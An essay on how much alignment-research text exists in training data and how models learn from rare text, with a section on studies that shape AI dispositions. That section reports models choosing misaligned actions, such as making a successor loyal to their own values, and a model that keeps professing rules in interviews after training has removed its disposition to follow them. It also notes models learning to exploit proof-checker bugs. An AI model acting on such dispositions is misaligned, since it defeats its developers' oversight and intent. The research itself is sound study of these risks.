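Alignment research is much closer in volume to machine-learning papers than to code or mathematics. Even the high estimate for machine-learning papers is less than a tenth the size of Nemotron-CC-Math. Models would be short of machine-learning text too if they learned only from papers, but they also train on the code of machine-learning libraries and experiments. Much of that code is also useful for empirical alignment work, though it helps little with conceptual questions.

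### 100 million tokens in a training run

The developers of the coding model Mellum2 have published the size of its pretraining corpus. It has about 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). If such a corpus contained 100 million tokens of alignment writing, once each, the share would be:

100,000,000 ÷ 10,600,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000094

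That is 9.4 tokens in every million. If the training run lasted 60 days at a constant speed, the model would train on alignment text for 49 seconds. In a corpus of the same size, all of MegaMath would take about two days, and all of The Stack v3 would take nearly 28.

Developers already repeat mathematical text to raise its share of training data. One of the training mixes in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes 73 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC-Math four times, which brings their share to 1.3 percent of roughly 23 trillion tokens. Developers would have to repeat 100 million tokens of alignment text almost 1,400 times to reach 1.3 percent of Mellum2's smaller corpus. BigCode capped repetition at five passes over its data when it trained StarCoder 2. Five passes over the alignment text would raise its share of Mellum2's corpus to 47 tokens per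 million.

### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

Comparing papers with papers avoids most of these problems, since they are similar in length and have passed similar reviews. A 2026 project classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place that year.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point rubric. The project published its rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, and acknowledged that the line between safety and the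 neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. That share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5 percent in 2023 (101 of 6,619) and 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 of 11,979). Three-quarters of the safety papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, so training data that ended in 2024 could include only a quarter of them.

About one paper in twelve at the 2026 conferences was on safety. Most of the growth has been in experimental subjects, and there are still few papers on theory or strategy. Interpretability has 657 papers, alignment training 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail) 298, and red-teaming 286. Agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason, has 27, and strategy and forecasting has 8.

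Those 35 papers are 1.5 percent of the safety papers and about one in 1,600 of all the papers at the three conferences. At 10,000 to 20,000 tokens each, they total 350,000 to 700,000 tokens, about one to two times the length of the AI safety textbook measured earlier. Some conceptual papers must be counted under other subjects, such as scalable oversight, which has 164 papers and covers ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The true number is therefore higher than 35, but probably still a small part of the total.

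Conference counts also miss much of the field. They exclude workshop papers, preprints that never reached a conference, reports and blog posts, and these three conferences accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions. Some subjects that matter a great deal to alignment researchers hardly appear. The classification found 9 papers on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Conference counts probably miss an even larger share of conceptual writing, because so much of it appears on forums.

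Most new safety papers now come from researchers outside the organisations that built the field. The project searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the connections, far too few to explain the change. The outside researchers' work adds to the text on interpretability and robustness, but perhaps adds less to the arguments about threat models and agency that began inside those organisations.

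### Georgetown's broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, deliberately uses a much broader definition of AI safety. It counts any research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with "minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes alignment, robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing, and how people interact with AI systems. Staff labelled a sample of articles by this definition. The group used the labels to develop a classifier and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. It advises readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

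The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* classifies about 2 percent of some 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, or around 24,000, as safety research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) publicized the 2 percent figure and put the number of safety papers at about 30,000 over five years. It also reported that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers and 1 percent of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021.

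The group's current tables cover 2019 to 2024. They list 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The figures for China, 6,772 articles and 12 percent, imply almost the same total. That total is 24 times the number of papers the conference classification found, even though the classification runs two years later.

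Most of the difference comes from how each project defines safety and which publications it covers. The Observatory's definition would include an article about bias in a hiring system or explanations of a medical diagnosis, which the conference classification would usually put under fairness or explainability. The Observatory also draws on a database of 260 million scholarly articles, while the conference project covered three selective venues.

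The broader definition gives the lower percentage, 2 percent against 4.2, mainly because the two figures cover different years. From 2019 to 2022, before the rapid growth in safety papers, the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7 percent. The broader definition gives a share nearly three times as high for roughly the same period. The Observatory also divides by a much larger body of research, in which computer vision and robotics make up almost half of the articles.

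The ratios depend heavily on how alignment research is defined. At 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per paper, the 2,328 conference papers contain 23 to 47 million tokens, towards the lower end of the narrow estimate. The Stack v3 is 105,000 to 210,000 times as large. At the same length, the Observatory's 56,000 articles would contain 560 million to 1.1 billion tokens, which is around or above the top of the broad estimate. The Stack v3 would then be only 4,400 to 8,800 times as large, and MegaMath 330 to 660 times. The machine-learning literature might be only a few times as large, since many papers on robustness or explainability would count as both alignment and machine-learning research.

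The broader definition adds tens of thousands of papers but not much conceptual alignment research, because the Observatory's rules normally exclude research agendas and theoretical inquiry into the content of fairness or ethics. An article is also less likely to count if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future work. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on systems that learn goals of their own did both, so it might not have qualified.

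## Experiments on how models learn from rare text

How much a model learns from 100 million tokens of alignment writing in a corpus of more than 10 trillion depends on how often each idea appears, in how many different wordings, and whether the model can look the text up later. Researchers have tested all three factors, mostly with small models and simple facts. A few experiments test dispositions, and hardly any test research skill.

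### How often a model must see a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of the questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did.

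People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on those.

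Their count overstates how often a model sees each fact, since only a third of the matching documents they checked contained enough information to answer the question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got exact counts by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of imaginary people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. In most experiments, they reworded each biography every time it came up in training. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

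Modern models therefore have enough room to store a small literature. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of this kind of knowledge. At the same density, 100 million tokens of alignment writing (about 60 million words) would contain at most 41 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, storing those bits would take a tiny part of a modern model.

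The surrounding text matters more. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token before every useful passage, much like putting a website's name at the top of its pages, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of only 2. A developer could label alignment papers and forum posts in the same way with almost no extra work.

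Experiments from 2026 give similar exposure counts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), 360-million-parameter models trained on a corpus containing invented facts. Their scores on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. In the natural-text experiments of *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall improved as exposures rose from about 10 to 100.

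*What the Loss Curve Misses* also compares ordinary training with a cheaper method that stores numbers in four bits. On synthetic data, the four-bit method raised the loss by 0.32 when every fact counted equally, but by 0.04 when common facts counted for more, as they do in the normal measure of loss. Developers who watch only the normal measure could therefore fail to notice that a model has lost rare knowledge, including knowledge of alignment.

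A model can see a text many times and still not learn it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text in different proportions. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30 percent or less of the mix, but recalled about 80 percent of the facts at 40 percent. Longer training barely helped. At 20 percent, the model saw each biography about 200 times and still recalled almost nothing. A 70-million-parameter model failed after about 3,000 exposures.

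Gu and colleagues attribute this to a small model's limited capacity. Training lowers the loss most when that capacity goes to patterns that come up often, so a rare fact gets no space until the model is large enough or the fact is common enough. Larger models had lower thresholds. They found the same sudden jump when they taught models a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

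An alignment idea explained in one of every hundred documents in the Alignment Research Dataset appears there about 140 times, which by most of these counts would be enough for a model to recall it fairly well. Three exposures would be too few, as with an objection that appears in one post and two replies.

Even the 140 exposures would be about 75 billion tokens apart in a corpus of 10.6 trillion. At a share of 20 percent, the 410-million-parameter model saw each biography about every 640 million tokens and failed to learn them. The leading models are much larger, which lowers the threshold, but Gu and colleagues tested models only up to 6.9 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether it falls far enough. A developer can avoid much of the problem by saving the alignment text for midtraining. In a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, the same exposures would be about 350 million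 tokens apart, close to the spacing at which the 410-million-parameter model learned the biographies.

### How often developers can repeat the same text

The simplest way to increase exposure is to train on the same documents again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, to see how quickly repeated text loses its value. Training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion different tokens. The benefit of more repetition fell quickly after about 16 passes.

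They fitted a formula to these results. If a corpus has U unique tokens and the model rereads it R times after the first pass, the training is worth about as much as one pass over this many fresh tokens:

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

For a corpus of 100 million tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes over the corpus | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
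| 4 | 400 million | 372 million |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 1.05 billion |
| 100 | 10 billion | 1.6 billion |

By this formula, no amount of rereading could make 100 million tokens worth more than 1.6 billion. That is less than 2 percent of the mathematics in the 300-billion-token training runs described in the previous section.

Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole training set, whereas a developer would repeat only the alignment text and keep adding new text on other subjects. Sedova, Seto and colleagues tested this arrangement in more than 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They mixed a small target corpus, such as 100 million tokens of German or of mathematical web pages, with a practically unlimited supply of English web text. The models could train on the small corpus 15 to 20 times before their loss on that kind of text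 began to rise. The fresh English text seems to limit overfitting, in which a model learns the exact wording of its training data and gets worse at predicting new text.

Twenty passes over 100 million tokens would come to 2 billion tokens, or 4 percent of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage. A model would see an idea 100 times if it appeared in five documents. If the idea appeared in only one document, the model would see it 20 times, always in the same words, but this is still above the level at which models rarely learned anything.

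A second study suggests more caution. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text between one and seven times, and increased total training in proportion to model size. Mathematics did best at about five passes and the other three at fewer. Models benefited from more repetition in subjects whose text was easy to predict. If alignment essays are harder to predict than mathematics web pages, they might do best with fewer than five passes.

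In Li and colleagues' experiments, the unique text from the chosen subject was 2.5 to 10 percent of the training budget, so each extra pass displaced a lot of web text. But some of Sedova and colleagues' small corpora were well under 1 percent of the budget, which is closer to alignment writing's share. Their figure of 15 to 20 passes is probably the better guide, but their largest model had only 805 million parameters, and the best number of passes fell as models grew. Both teams also chose the best number by the model's loss on similar text, and a low loss on alignment essays does not mean the model can tell a good argument from a bad one.

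Sedova and colleagues also tested whether repeating a little excellent text works better than using more text of slightly lower quality. They ranked web pages by quality and compared the top 1 percent, 26 million tokens, with larger and less selective sets. In longer runs, the larger sets gave clearly better results. A developer who wants a model to learn alignment writing in general, and has only a small corpus, might therefore gain more by adding comment threads and loosely related papers than by repeating the best essays. If the developer wants the model to match the best essays, adding weaker text could teach it to imitate the weaker text instead.

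Changes to the training method can also help models learn more from limited text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a method that trains several models on the same 200 million tokens, with stronger safeguards against overfitting, and combines their predictions. With unlimited computing power, it should match a standard method that has 5.17 times as much text. If this carried over to alignment, 100 million tokens would be as useful as about 520 million, but training would take much more computing power.

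### Rewriting a small source as synthetic documents

Repeating a text gives a model more exposure to it but no new wordings. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement of a fact with training on varied examples of it. Models trained on the repeated statement often gave roughly correct answers when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others, but they scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Models trained on varied examples did better under strict marking.

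Developers can produce this variety with another model. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total, without the texts in its prompt. They first trained the model on the texts themselves, but it then answered worse than before, perhaps because heavy training on such a narrow collection damaged its general command of English.

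In their method, EntiGraph, a language model reads a document and lists its main people, places, objects and concepts. It then writes about how two or three of them at a time are related in that document. The number of combinations grows much faster than the list, so a short text can generate many different passages. EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on the larger set raised the Llama model's accuracy on four-option questions from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, a much bigger gain than plain paraphrases gave.

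Yang and colleagues stress that EntiGraph rearranges knowledge without adding any. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model that trains on both may still fail to connect A with C. A synthetic document can state that connection. In their mathematical model, accuracy levels off once the synthetic text has covered everything that follows from the source. EntiGraph could connect an objection in one alignment essay with an assumption in another if someone adapted it to work across documents. It could not supply a good reply that nobody has written, and it would repeat mistaken claims along with correct ones.

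*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later improved the method. It first scaled up EntiGraph and three similar methods to as many as 700 million synthetic tokens, but accuracy with all four levelled off below what the same model achieved by looking up the relevant passages. It then trained on equal parts rewritten documents and synthetic questions with explained answers. Accuracy kept rising with the amount of text until it passed the look-up method by a relative 2.6 percent. Questions about medical records also helped a model learn from stories, which suggests that the questions partly taught it how to recall what it had read.

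A larger model needed less synthetic text to match the results of looking the passages up. A 14-billion-parameter model needed 102 synthetic tokens for every source token, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813. For 100 million tokens of alignment writing, that would be about 10 billion and 81 billion synthetic tokens. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.1 percent of a 10.6-trillion-token corpus, which an AI company could easily fit in. Rewriting therefore looks like an effective and practical remedy for a simple lack of volume.

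Rewriting can also lose detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while pages in the source corpus averaged 1,243. The missing text may not matter to readers of a web page, but shortening a conceptual essay could easily remove its qualifications and answers to objections.

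All the tests in this part of the literature measure recall and comprehension. Yang and colleagues' test includes questions about what an author thinks of a subject. Answering them is close to knowing who holds which position in alignment and why. A model could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to tell which author is right.

### Looking text up instead of memorising it

A model does not need to remember a document that it can read when it answers a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the top three passages from a simple keyword search of Wikipedia. Accuracy rose for both common and rare facts, with the largest gains for rare ones. The search program did slightly worse on rare subjects, so retrieval reduced the disadvantage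 of rare text but did not entirely remove it.

Retrieval also did a little better than EntiGraph. The original Llama model answered 60.4 percent of Yang and colleagues' questions correctly with retrieved passages, while the model trained on synthetic documents answered 56.2 percent correctly without retrieval. Combining the two methods gave 62.6 percent. The search found the right article for more than 99 percent of questions, so most of the remaining errors were failures to use the text.

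The stronger model made better use of the article. With the whole text in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 51.3 to 86.1 percent, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 44.8 to 72.6 percent. Both models are old, but the result suggests that as models get better at using the text they are given, a small alignment literature becomes less of a handicap for any question it answers.

A context of, say, 1 million tokens could hold only 1 percent of the full 100 million tokens, but that would be enough for the 386,132-token AI safety textbook and several dozen papers. Choosing the papers could be harder than fitting them in. A search for a named person or event has an obvious target, and the test questions gave the article's title and author. But a researcher with a new proposal may need an old objection that used different terms, and may not know that it exists. A model with some memory of the field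 would have a better idea of what to look for, which is one reason to combine training with retrieval, as agents that search the literature already do.

Looking up a fact is also easier than learning a skill from a book. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested whether models could translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received a grammar book, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. Their translations were promising, but not as good as those of a person who had studied the same materials.

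Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested the grammar book's translated example sentences separately from its explanations and found that the examples accounted for almost all of the improvement in translation. Translation is only loosely similar to research, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model could learn to do research by reading explanations of it. In alignment, the equivalent of the example sentences would be records of researchers at work, which are scarce.

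### How much text it takes to change a disposition

Tice and colleagues built their blocklist to test whether talk about AI affects how models behave. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the text left after filtering. For the other two, they added about 1 percent synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one version's training text and badly in the other's.

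They then presented each model with thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' specification or to its own values. When told that it was an AI assistant, the model with ordinary training chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The filtered model did so 31 percent of the time, the model whose training included stories of bad behaviour 51 percent, and the model whose training included stories of good behaviour 9 percent.

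The synthetic documents, which averaged about 2,800 per question, described situations like those in the test, so the 9 percent partly reflects training on similar material. Tice and colleagues wrote no synthetic documents for a second set of questions, which came from textbooks. On this second set, the rate fell from 40 percent to 6 percent. The bad examples made no difference there, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that models will imitate the misaligned AI described in the alignment literature. But some other versions of the experiment produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

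The improvement persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the one with ordinary training. But it scored about 4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model on average across seven tests of general ability.

About 5 billion synthetic tokens went into pretraining and another 500 million into midtraining. Adding only 500 million near the end of training worked almost as well. That is still five times the size of a 100-million-token alignment corpus, and models wrote all of it, starting from questions based on existing articles, interviews and other texts. The amount of human-written text therefore does not tightly limit this kind of training.

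Tice and colleagues tested whether models chose the better of two written options, which is very different from acting well over a long task. They also did not test models that had gone through the extensive reinforcement learning now common at leading companies. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which the effect would fail. They used models with up to 110 billion parameters and up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining, and invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew.

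In the main experiment, the largest model trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the examples (2 percent) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter and repeated the experiment. This time the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time.

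The changed examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens (the paper gives both 45,000 and 80,000). They had more influence on the model's behavior than a body of text about a single set of rules that was nearly twice the size of a 100-million-token alignment corpus. In conversation, the model still gave correct answers about the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, so an interview would not have revealed that it had lost the disposition to do so.

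The charter also had two rules that appeared in midtraining but not in the later examples. Midtraining raised the largest model's rate of following these rules from 19 to 53 percent, and a 27-billion-parameter model's rate from 26 to 37 percent. Some of the midtraining documents showed clerks applying the two rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with general descriptions of clerks who obey the rules, the gains shrank in both models. As with Kalamang, models learned more from examples than from descriptions.

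Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, charter midtraining made a difference of 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, mainly in a single artificial setting, and AI companies may have better methods. Other results are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues' summary of the field, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* found that such effects can persist through reinforcement learning, while a team at OpenAI found that they tended to disappear after training on reasoning.

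The stress test does not refute Tice and colleagues, since nothing in their post-training rewarded the misaligned choice. Together, the two studies suggest that a modest amount of text can give a model a disposition, but that later training toward the opposite behavior can easily undo it. Producing a lot of text about good conduct is easy, but it may be harder to guarantee that post-training data doesn't contain a few hundred bad examples.

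### From knowledge to discovery

Baines and colleagues also tried to teach models a skill. They invented "Python 4", a version of Python in which every line ends in two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They midtrained models on tens of millions of tokens about the language, then trained them on example programs that used four of its unusual rules. The models became better at using those four rules, but their use of four others that had appeared only in midtraining declined. A model trained on text about a research method may likewise fail to use it if post-training rewards only other methods.

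*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring research ability. It defines a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data, and a monofact as a statement that appears there exactly once. A high proportion of monofacts indicates that many more true statements remain unseen, just as a naturalist who keeps finding species only once can expect to find new ones. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things are true, should then give more probability to statements it has never seen, some of which will be discoveries and others false.

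To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given level of gene activity. They varied the proportion of monofacts in the training sets and counted how often the models produced the exact answer for cases published after the models' original training data ended. A higher proportion of monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, and a lack of variety in the other training sets could not explain the difference.

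This complicates the case for repetition and rewriting. A fact that appears once is hard for a model to recall, but a collection of such facts seems to help it predict new ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that the benefit weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A developer who repeated 100 million tokens of alignment writing 20 times could end up with a model that recalls the literature better but contributes fewer new ideas. If the result carries over to alignment text, including many different documents would be better than including many copies of the famous ones.

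The result may not carry over to alignment research. In both tasks, correct answers have a fixed form, so a computer can check them against known results. Checking matters because a model produces errors along with discoveries. According to the theory, if half of the plausible new statements a model produces are true, it will make one discovery for each false claim, and if a tenth are true, it will make one for every nine false claims. A chemist can test ten proposed materials in a laboratory, but ten new arguments about how an AI system might come to deceive its developers would each need a careful reader, and the readers might disagree. The experiment also gives the model its question in advance and measures only its guess at the answer.

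## Comparisons with other small or disputed fields

Language models do very well at code and mathematics, which both have far more text than alignment research and answers that a computer can check. Either advantage might have been enough alone, so this success doesn't show which one mattered. Fields with only one of these advantages are more informative. Formal proof has a very reliable checker but a small human-written literature. Philosophy has a large literature, but philosophers still disagree about many of its main questions.

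### Formal proof in Lean

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language with some symbols, and other mathematicians read them to decide whether they are right. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

Most carefully reviewed Lean code is in Mathlib, a library that mathematicians have built over about nine years. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) puts it at 2.358 million lines. Many of these lines contain no mathematics. A user replying to *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025), which announced Mathlib's two-millionth line, found that nearly a fifth of the lines were blank and about a sixth were comments.

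Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, has about 25 to 60 million tokens if its lines average 10 to 25 tokens, counting blank lines. The public extract *Mathlib4* is consistent with this estimate. Its 193,047 entries take up 110 megabytes, or about 34 million tokens at the ratio of tokens to bytes for code in The Stack v3. The narrow estimate for alignment research is 30 to 100 million tokens, so Mathlib is probably no larger than the alignment literature.

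In early 2025, Yin and Gao made the same complaint about Lean that Carlsmith makes about alignment. In *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs*, they noted that ReProver, a leading theorem-proving model, had trained on only 57 million tokens, and they thought it impractical to expect good performance from so little data. They also observed that GPT-4o could explain Lean theorems very well but was disappointing at proving them.

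To get more training data, Yin and Gao generated theorems by machine. A Lean proof is a series of commands, called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Yin and Gao started from theorems in Mathlib and tried many different tactics on them. They treated each new state as a possible theorem, and any sequence of tactics that completed the proof from there as a proof of that theorem. This produced 4.7 million theorems and 1 billion tokens, over 17 times as many as ReProver's training set. A model trained on them beat ReProver on two sets of test problems.

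### How a model learns from a proof checker

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, relied much less on existing proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then trained on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing the state of a proof with the tactic that a person used next.
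3. Another model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslation was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the statement happened to say.
4. For each statement, the network suggested tactics and estimated how hard the rest of the proof would be. A search program tried the most promising tactics in Lean and continued from the states they led to.
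5. When Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the network trained on the successful steps. It then attempted more problems, and the cycle repeated.

The fifth step turns a model's own attempts into reliable training data. Most of a weak model's attempts fail, but the checker easily discards the failures. Training on the few successes then improves the next round of attempts. Synthetic alignment essays have no such checker to remove the bad ones.

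AlphaProof also gives some evidence about which advantage mattered. The network trained on the human proofs before reinforcement learning began, and its success rate on unseen problems then rose throughout reinforcement learning without any more of them. By the end, it could solve about 30 percent of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a short search, while earlier versions could not solve that many even with far longer searches. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry and, together with a separate geometry system, matched the score of a silver medallist.

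AlphaProof learned from a large amount of text overall, though little of it was formal. It was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, close to the size of MegaMath, and also needed a million problems written by people. Hubert and colleagues say the pretraining was essential for the network to learn from the much smaller formal datasets. The Lean case therefore shows that a model can overcome a shortage of text in one specialised form if related text is plentiful and a checker is available, but not that a checker makes up for a shortage of text on the whole subject.

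### Formal proving in late 2026

Formal proving has advanced quickly since Yin and Gao's complaint. In January 2026, a system called Aleph solved PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems, according to the references in *h1* (2026), a paper on automated proving. By then, researchers could train on much more machine-written Lean. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), for instance, used about 1 billion tokens of Lean and related mathematics, including proofs another model produced during its own training.

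Ordinary mathematicians noticed the change a little later. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that translating a research paper into Lean with a language model was difficult in February 2026 and produced very poor code. But within a month, Taylor and a collaborator had formalised two of their papers, and by November more than a dozen people in their research community had done the same. One colleague, who had no experience with Lean before March, has since produced several million lines of code.

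In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Around 45 percent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Proofs have also become much longer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a researcher at Anthropic found with Claude has about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The day after the proof was announced, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the proof through the checker and had full confidence in it.

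Less than two years ago, formal proof had too little training data, but models have now written far more Lean than people have. The four AI-generated libraries that Asher and Pellegrino examined total about 10.9 million lines. The Fermat and Riemann proofs bring the total to about 41 million, which is more than anyone can read and about 17 times the size of Mathlib.

Developers have published little about how they trained the models behind these results, so AlphaProof is still better evidence about the mechanism. Part of the newest models' ability may come from general reasoning learned from code and ordinary mathematics.

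### What Lean does not check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. Xena gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Zero is a natural number in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, but Lean still accepts the statement as properly written.

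People therefore still have to compare the code with the mathematics. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and for about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen found a mismatch between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem and its Lean proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

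Checking that a theorem is stated correctly can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups has one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and a formal version of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in that classification. Definitions in formal alignment work, such as the definition of an agent, need the same kind of checking.

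A checker can also have bugs, and a model trained against it might learn to exploit them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, although Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. Developers responded with more independent checkers, including one that has been formally proved correct. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to fix flaws in the people or models that judge conceptual work.

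Even in Lean, models seem to have improved most at what the checker tests. Good library code has to be correct, but it should also be easy for others to reuse. Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written ones. In the AI-generated libraries, 14 to 37 percent of definitions and results were marked private, so no other file could use them, compared with 1 to 4 percent in the human-written libraries. The AI-generated proofs also had more intermediate facts inside one long proof, where a person might have written a separate lemma that others could use.

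*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found a similar pattern in 96 projects from OpenAI's release. A proof can be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and then referring back to it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the shortening possible this way, while Mathlib's achieved 73 percent. Among proofs that did not call Lean's automation, the figures were 55 and 86 percent.

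This comparison is useful because correctness and reusability come from the same models and roughly the same training text. The difference fits the view that checkability matters more than volume, but it has other explanations. Mathlib has had years of revision. Its community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which contain about as many inline claims as some of the AI-generated libraries. Long, self-contained proofs may therefore partly reflect the code's purpose. But that can't explain the private results, since the archive has few of them.

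### Philosophy, a large literature without a checker

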